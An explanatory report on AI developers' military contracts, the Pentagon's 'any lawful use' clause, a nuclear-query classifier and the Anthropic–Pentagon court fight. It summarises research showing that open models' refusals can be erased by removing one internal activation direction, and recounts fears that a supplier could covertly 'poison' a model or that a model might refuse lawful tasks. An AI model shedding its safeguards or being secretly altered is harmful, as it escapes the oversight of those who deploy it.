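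OpenAI also claimed that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes could not loosen it. The blogger drew337494 quotes this claim in *Perfectly Transparent* but is unsure about it. The published text gives reason for doubt, since it cites the directive by its January 2023 date in a sentence about testing but refers only to undated "Department policy" in the clause on human control. The difference matters because President Trump has since ordered a new version of the directive.

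The cloud-only rule is a more substantial limit because it doesn't depend on what the law allows. A drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre, but while the link works, a cloud model could choose targets and send them to a whole group of drones. A classifier might detect a request for targets but not whether an officer will read the answer or a program will pass it straight to a weapon. OpenAI said it could verify independently that nobody crossed its red lines, but outsiders can't check how much of the classified traffic its staff can see.

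After criticism of the agreement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced further terms in March. The Intercept (2026) reported that they were meant to prevent domestic spying and included an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would not use the service. Some observers had suspected from the start that the safeguards might be "completely toothless", as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* put it. That fairly describes the clause on autonomous weapons, but not the decision to keep the models off drones.

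### What the six companies' terms cover

The companies' public terms vary widely. The table gives the date of each version where one is known.

| Company and terms | Weapons development | Autonomous weapons and targeting | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy (November 2026) | Banned, including guidance software | Pentagon terms banned lethal autonomous warfare; no known ban on helping officers choose targets | Not mentioned |
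| OpenAI, usage policies (October 2025) | Banned, including nuclear weapons | Public ban on using weapons; the Pentagon contract is looser | Not mentioned |
| Google, generative AI policy (December 2024) | Weapons not named | Human supervision for some high-risk automated decisions | Not mentioned |
| xAI, acceptable use policy (January 2025) | Bans weapons of mass destruction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
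| Meta, Llama 4 policy (April 2025) | Banned | Covered by a ban on military use | Covered by a ban on nuclear applications |
| Microsoft, code of conduct for business AI services | No general ban on military work | Human oversight of decisions that could seriously affect people | Not mentioned |

Meta's policy looks the strictest, but in November 2024 the company announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. Google signed a classified agreement that spring and does not appear to have published it. An armed force that negotiates its own contract may therefore never have to follow the public terms that bind a small drone company with an ordinary account.

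None of the six mentions nuclear command by name. A general rule about high-stakes decisions might prevent a model from ordering a launch, but it might not cover a summary that the president reads before deciding. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not cover it either, since a person would still give the order. A developer would have to name this kind of advice in the contract to restrict it.

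### Preventing nuclear weapons and maintaining them

Developers already do some nuclear work. Anthropic's best-known project is a classifier it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains American warheads and tries to keep nuclear weapons out of other hands. NNSA's experts know which questions are dangerous but can't publish classified knowledge, and Anthropic did not want to give them its users' conversations. They found a way around both problems:

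1. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. They tested it on artificial conversations, so no user data was needed.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a classifier was 96 percent accurate in early tests. It caught about 95 percent of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones.

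Such a small test can't rule out false alarms in ordinary use. A classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless conversations still has about a 5 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). Even a 1 percent rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic did see more false alarms when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and it had to further review related conversations to recognise that the flagged ones were harmless.

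In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It said scientists at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would use the model for scientific research and for work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. OpenAI also said that researchers with security clearances would review the nuclear uses and advise on safety. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. In July 2025 Anthropic expanded access to Claude to about 10,000 people at Livermore.

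The NNSA classifier is meant to stop someone without nuclear weapons from getting help to build one, while work at a weapons laboratory can help a state maintain the weapons it already has. A terrorist and a Los Alamos physicist could ask the same question about how plutonium behaves under pressure, and a classifier can't distinguish between them based on the question alone. The developer has to know who is asking and decide which governments it is willing to help.

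The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992. It relies on experiments and computer simulations to find faults in ageing warheads, and supporters of laboratory work can argue that better simulations could help prevent an accident. But the same skills are useful for designing a new warhead, so a developer that accepts the safety work depends on its cleared staff to notice if the project changes, and on the laboratory to show them the work. The classifier would do little to reassure someone who objects to anyone having nuclear weapons, because it does not affect existing arsenals.

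### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards no longer apply when a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose numerical weights anyone can download. Users can run the model on their own computers without a classifier, and the developer has no account to close. The only remaining limits are the licence and the model's trained refusals.

Refusals are easy to remove from an open model. Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusals in 13 open models depended largely on a single pattern in their internal activity. When the researchers erased that pattern, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused and lost little of their other abilities.

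A licence does little to stop a foreign army from using a model it can download. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool, despite Meta's ban on military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw a model the researchers already had. The known evidence showed research rather than use in the field.

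Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues showed in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that removing text about biological threats from the training data made that knowledge much harder to restore. The same method might work for details of nuclear weapons design, but it is much less suited to preventing military targeting, which uses ordinary skills such as summarising reports and comparing locations.

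## What draws developers into military contracts

Developers can easily drop the limits they set on military use, and several have. Military customers bring revenue, access to classified work and the goodwill of the government that regulates the industry. Many executives also believe that democracies need the best AI, and they expect a rival to sell whatever they refuse to sell.

### What the contracts are worth

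The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July 2025, a month after a similar one with OpenAI. Each company could earn up to $200 million for building AI agents for a range of military tasks. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes that the Pentagon pays the full $800 million only if it takes up every option in all four contracts. OpenAI's contract runs for two years, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). If the others do too, each company could earn at most about $100 million a year.

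The table compares that sum with each company's revenue around the time of signing. The OpenAI figure comes from Breaking Defense, the Alphabet and Anthropic figures from the companies, and the xAI figure from press reports of what it told investors. "Annualised" means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Developer | Revenue | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |
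| OpenAI | $10 billion (annualised) | 1% |
| Anthropic | $5 billion (annualised) | 2% |
| xAI | $500 million (expected for 2025) | 20% |

The contract could matter much only to xAI, which may help explain why it accepted the Pentagon's terms early. xAI was also the only frontier developer to make a full bid in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI's bid covered only software to turn voice commands into digital instructions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has since grown several times over, so the same sum would matter even less to them now.

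Developers have more at stake in their other business than in the military contracts themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that when xAI won its Pentagon contract, it also announced a listing that lets every federal agency buy its products. A developer that falls out with the Pentagon can also lose customers that are Pentagon contractors. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains how this happened after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under one of the laws the Pentagon used, the ban covers anything a contractor uses to carry out an affected contract. A software firm that had built part of a military product with Claude might have to rebuild it with another model. Within two months of the designation, the trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships.

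Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue earns a tenth of it from companies that also do some military work. If those customers all switch to a rival to avoid keeping two sets of tools, the developer loses $500 million a year, five times the most it could earn from its own Pentagon contract. The one-tenth share is invented, but the example shows why a fairly small contract can give the Pentagon a lot of leverage.

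Federal officials also decide which AI chips companies may export and how strictly to regulate new models. No public evidence shows that a developer obtained a favourable rule by taking a military contract. Still, executives have a reason not to antagonise the government while it makes those decisions.

### Access to classified work

Classified work gives developers information as well as money. Under the 2025 contracts that Biddle obtained, the Pentagon could brief developers on missions and threats and give them datasets for testing their models on military tasks. Developers can hardly get such material elsewhere, and it would help them build products for other agencies and contractors.

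Access to classified networks used to be hard to get, which protected any company that already had it. Valinsky (2026) writes in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that Claude was until recently the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, newer companies said that getting onto secret and top-secret networks had taken 18 months or longer, but took less than three months after the break with Anthropic. Faster approval made it much easier for the Pentagon to replace a supplier that held out for its own terms.

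### Three companies change their policies

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version barred users from harming themselves or others and still prohibited developing or using weapons, but it dropped "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. OpenAI first said it wanted clearer, more readable rules, and later added that it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

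The second reason is more convincing because the old wording was already clear. Lucy Suchman, who had criticised DARPA's AI program in 1984, told The Intercept that the change seemed to allow support for military operations as long as the work did not count as weapons development. That December, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence firm Anduril on defences against drones.

In November 2024, Meta kept its ban on military uses of Llama but made an exception for US defence agencies and contractors. Mobile World Live noted at the time that Llama's terms prohibited military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the contractors included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. He argued that a global standard for open AI models was likely to emerge, and that it should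 be American rather than Chinese. One early use was summarising aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI was also adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

The announcement came days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool built on Llama, and Gizmodo connected the two at the time. In September 2025, Meta also opened Llama to key US allies, which it announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

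Google withdrew its 2018 weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out any category of use. Hassabis and Google DeepMind had both signed a separate 2018 pledge against letting machines decide to kill, but Google, DeepMind's parent company, had not.

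Meta and Google gave similar reasons, which support working with democratic armed forces but don't show that a company should have no limits of its own. Anthropic makes much the same argument about democracies and still kept two limits. It is also hard to tell belief from self-interest when both favour the same contract. Giving up revenue to act on a belief is better evidence that a company holds it. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though that is the company's own figure.

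### "Any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon began requiring developers to drop such limits if they wanted to sell it AI services. In an AI strategy memo signed on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

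The clause changes who interprets the limits. Under a usage policy, the developer decides what its rules mean and can stop serving a customer who breaks them. Under the clause, the government's lawyers decide whether a use is lawful, and anything no law forbids is allowed. This is simpler for the Pentagon, because officers don't have to remember different rules for each supplier.

The memo also orders officials to get the newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for future purchases. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model doesn't behave as people intend. Thirty days leaves little time to test a finished military system with its own instructions and data.

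The memo set out seven lead projects. One would build agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another would turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third would change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memo doesn't explain. The published text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it refers to classified annexes.

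Another of the seven is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. It opened to about 3 million people in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. About 1.3 million people had used it within five months. Officials told Axios that the clause hardly matters for unclassified work like this.

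A developer can accept the "all lawful uses" clause and still supply a model that refuses some requests. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI agreed to the clause on GenAI.mil but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its ordinary safeguards. Google and xAI had accepted the clause earlier and also removed some restrictions from their models.

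The clause has more effect on classified networks, where officers plan real operations. OpenAI signed its agreement for those networks on 27 February. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, covering secret and top-secret networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Oracle joined a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). Emil Michael told reporters that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, including everything in Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

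### Two firms and one limit

A small example shows why rival developers find it hard to keep a shared limit. Suppose developers A and B both refuse to let the Pentagon use their models in fully autonomous weapons. The points below, with A's listed first, are invented and combine each firm's profit with how much its managers value the limit.

| | B holds the limit | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A holds the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
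| A drops it | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both firms would rather keep the limit together (3 points each) than drop it together (2 each). But if B keeps it, A can get 4 points by dropping it and taking the whole contract. If B drops it, A gets 2 points by dropping it too and nothing by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the limit whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both drop it and end up with 2 points each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

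In early 2026, one person familiar with OpenAI's deliberations told Albergotti that some employees wanted the company on GenAI.mil so as not to give xAI's Grok an advantage. While Anthropic held out, a senior official told Axios that the administration was confident OpenAI and Google would accept "all lawful use" for classified work too, though other sources were much less sure. Such a prediction can help make itself true, because a firm that expects its rivals to give in has more reason to do so first.

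The example assumes that the two models are interchangeable. If A's model is clearly better, the Pentagon may accept A's limit to get it. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude, which they considered superior, according to Republic World. In September an official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, though partly because GenAI.mil lacked features such as access to email. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He had an interest in saying so, but models improve so quickly that no supplier can count on staying ahead for the length of a contract.

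Staff and customers can also reward a refusal. Suppose a firm that holds out alone gets 3 points because researchers want to work there and some customers trust it more. If B drops the limit, A gets 3 points by keeping it and only 2 by dropping it too. B still gets 4 points by selling and would get only 3 by returning to the limit, so one firm refuses, the other sells, and neither has a reason to change. This is closer to what happened in 2026 than the first version, since Anthropic refused and its main competitors signed.

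The Pentagon can also change the points. If it penalized A 2 points for holding out, A would get 1, less than the 2 it gets by giving in. Whatever its legal merits, the designation of Anthropic showed other developers that the Pentagon could penalize them for holding out. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

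Military deals caused OpenAI and Google problems with their employees, but both companies still went ahead with their classified agreements. OpenAI spent months considering whether its staff would accept the GenAI.mil deployment, Albergotti reported, and Google's quick acceptance gave its competitors an argument to use with recruits. Employees then protested in the joint letter of February 2026 and a second letter at Google in April, and Caitlin Kalinowski and Alex Turner resigned.

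The joint letter was an attempt to move both firms to the top left of the table. However, a formal agreement between competitors to refuse a customer's terms might break American antitrust law. A statute would solve the problem more reliably, because neither firm could gain by dropping a limit that the law required of both.

### Political favour

On 30 April 2026, the day before the Pentagon announced its deals with Anthropic's rivals, Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" at a Senate hearing, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Other executives could see that a public dispute with the administration might bring similar attacks on them.

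But a strong product could win back some favour. Valinsky reported that the White House reopened talks with Anthropic in April, after the company unveiled Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. President Trump said that month that Anthropic was "shaping up". The Pentagon still kept the designation, and Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment".

Personal connections make these decisions harder for outsiders to judge. The startup Reflection, one of the companies the Pentagon chose in May, has backing from 1789 Capital, an investment firm where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. No public evidence shows that this connection affected the choice.

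### The Defense Production Act

The government could also try to force a developer to sell. Under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, the president can require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. Wilfully disobeying such an order is a crime that carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

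Amodei wrote in his February statement that the Pentagon had threatened both to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the act to remove Claude's safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have used the act against Anthropic.

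The act probably doesn't reach that far. An order for Claude as Anthropic already sells it would resemble an order for ventilators, but Anthropic doesn't make a version without safeguards, and the government's own rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. A supplier can also reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that Congress gave the president broad power over goods and services needed for defence. No court appears to have decided the question for an AI model. Most of the act's powers are also temporary, so the threat depends on Congress renewing them.

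The Pentagon's power to compel a developer also has a practical limit, because removing safeguards may take skilled researchers, who can resign or do the work badly. The Pentagon has less need to force one developer to sell when several others have agreed to its terms.

### Does taking part buy influence?

Developers that work with the military often argue that they can make its use of AI more careful. The 2025 contracts gave all four developers a formal way to try. They agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of upcoming models and take part in tabletop exercises. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

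The results on policy are discouraging. Six months after the companies took on this advisory role, Hegseth issued a memo ordering the department to use models without usage-policy limits. Outsiders don't know what the companies advised, or whether the memo would have been worse without them. Anthropic had the strongest position of any developer while Claude was the only model on the classified network, but it could not keep its two limits in the contract. Its influence shrank as the Pentagon found substitutes.

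Developers that take military contracts may have more say over the details. The Intercept obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase when the company objected. If so, taking part gave OpenAI some influence over the terms. But a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract and later withdrew that statement, and the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the 27 February version.

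That later version also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at the commands that run operations. The engineers could see how officers use the model, which Anthropic could not do through Palantir. The government blacked out the whole section on oversight, so it is unclear what the engineers could do about misuse. An engineer whose job is to help officers use the system may also be reluctant to tell them to stop.

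Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to the advisory role itself. She told Biddle that developers have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that independent assessments would serve the public better. The Pentagon has reason to ask developers, because they know things about their models that outsiders don't, but relying on their answers alone would be risky.

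### Pressure on Chinese developers

Chinese companies face broader legal duties. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages private companies to share technology with the armed forces. Little is publicly known about how officials apply this pressure to particular AI developers, or how often they need to. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused military work, but a private refusal would be hard to detect.

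The Chinese developer DeepSeek once banned military use of its early open models "in any way", a stricter rule than most American companies had. In January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no such ban. DeepSeek isn't known to have given a military reason for the change, and companies often choose the MIT licence for software they want others to adopt.

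In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The official's claim is difficult to check. In October, Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's model. Anyone can download the model, as Chinese military researchers had done with Llama, so Norinco could have used it without DeepSeek's cooperation.

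## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The lawsuits that followed concerned what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and did not decide whether the limits were wise. One court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and another for the Pentagon in September.

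### From security clearance to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in August 2025 the company agreed to supply all three branches of government. The terms for military users already contained both limits. The Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026, according to the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

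The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for its "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language by email. Amodei wrote that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

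Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's question about Claude's part in the January raid on Venezuela as a reason to distrust the company. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the raid, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

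On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

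### The ban and the war

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

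The next day, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Although Hegseth had just called Claude a national security risk, US forces kept using it with the Maven targeting system to support the war during the phase-out period.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under two separate laws on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

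The State Department and the Treasury had already dropped Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to authorise it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for dangerous nuclear questions, had sent the company stop-work orders.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It filed the second suit in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, go directly there. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, found only one earlier use of either law on the public record, from September 2025.

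### The Pentagon's argument

An officer who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will work. If it refuses a lawful task during a battle, there may be no time to find out why and no other system ready. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms restricted the military beyond what the law required and gave the company an operational veto. He also cited the disputed exchange about missile defence.

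The Pentagon says testing cannot remove this worry. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't fully evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. A supplier with strong views about military uses might train its next model to refuse more of them, and testers might not notice.

The dispute also concerns accountability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But it argues that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

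Nobody disputes that the Pentagon could have simply stopped buying Claude instead of making a designation. Its lawyers argued that this would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. That is probably the best reason for a designation, since Claude Gov reached the military through partners such as Palantir. However, Lin found no mention of this argument in Michael's assessment, and she noted that ordinary procurement rules can also exclude subcontractors.

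### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic says it disclosed two narrow limits and that the Pentagon punished it for defending them in public. The limits were written into terms that the Pentagon's partners had accepted, whereas a saboteur would hide what the product will do. They had been in force for about two years, and the company says that outside the contract talks it received only praise for Claude's performance.

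Anthropic also says it had no way to interfere in an operation, because it can influence a military model only through training, before the Pentagon tests and deploys it. The government at first claimed otherwise. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, left out this claim and discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer, government lawyers said the real threat was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

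Anthropic's lawyers also pointed to the contradiction between Hegseth's two threats in February and the government's later interest in Mythos, the company's model for finding security flaws. According to news reports cited in Lin's judgment, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos. The Pentagon could answer that it needed time to replace Claude safely, and that using a model to find software flaws is less risky than relying on one in combat. But its claim that an urgent danger left no time for a hearing is hard to reconcile with 180 days of continued use of Claude.

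### Judge Lin: an open refusal is not sabotage

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the underlying dispute as a public debate over whether the military or a private company decides which uses of AI are safe. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without holding a trial.

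Congress passed § 3252 in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through the global technology trade. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering "covert acts or hacks", not openly stated contract terms. She wrote that, on the government's reading, a supplier could become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

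Hegseth also skipped required steps. By law, he had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters discussed none. The Pentagon's own rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

On free speech, Lin concluded that the government would not have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused quietly. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Lin found no recorded concern about Anthropic's trustworthiness from before the dispute became public.

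The breadth of the ban also counted against the government. Courts give the government more freedom when it chooses its suppliers than when it regulates private companies. Hegseth's order about "any commercial activity" went far beyond choosing suppliers, and government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the ban. She thought this would have mattered, because the company could have corrected Michael's belief that Anthropic had access to deployed models. She rejected the separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her judgment doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

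### The D.C. Circuit: training a model is manipulation

The appeals court had already shown more deference to the Pentagon, declining on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

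Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and one, by Thayer, supported the government. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Section 4713, part of a 2018 law, is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on the conservative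 news site RedState, quotes him as accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list this way. For example, a stadium's ban on "knives, guns and other items" probably doesn't cover food. Katsas replied that the law uses "manipulate" twice, once for what someone does to the product and once for the effect on how it works, and that the word doesn't always imply bad intent.

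MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. The majority noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. Katsas thought the department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

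The evidence of refusals looks weak for that conclusion. The only incident Lin's judgment describes is a problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial version of Claude and was soon fixed. Anthropic also says it had offered to allow missile defence uses. But the majority asked whether Hegseth could reasonably see a risk, without requiring proof that Claude had failed in combat, and courts seldom overrule a defence secretary on that question.

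Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply to every frontier model, and in the California case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

In her dissent, Henderson wrote that Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

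### Can both rulings be right?

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
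| Notice to Anthropic | Due before the ban | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation remains in force |

The D.C. Circuit said the rulings are compatible because the two laws differ. That difference explains the first four rows of the table but doesn't fully explain the next two, since the Constitution's protections for free speech and fair procedure apply in both courts.

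The courts differed partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's boycott, which are hard to defend as purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work. Even so, the courts disagreed about why Hegseth signed the two designations, though he signed both on the same day after the same quarrel.

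There is evidence for each view. At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic it could avoid the designation by accepting the clause. He said this before Amodei publicly refused, which suggests that the contract mattered, but news coverage of the dispute had already begun. Government lawyers also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so by their own account accepting the clause would not have removed the risk. The refusal and the criticism happened almost together, and no court can observe what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly.

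### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

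The billions are Anthropic's own estimate. The full measures were not in force for long, because Lin suspended the government-wide order and the boycott after four weeks. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth happened while her injunction protected the company.

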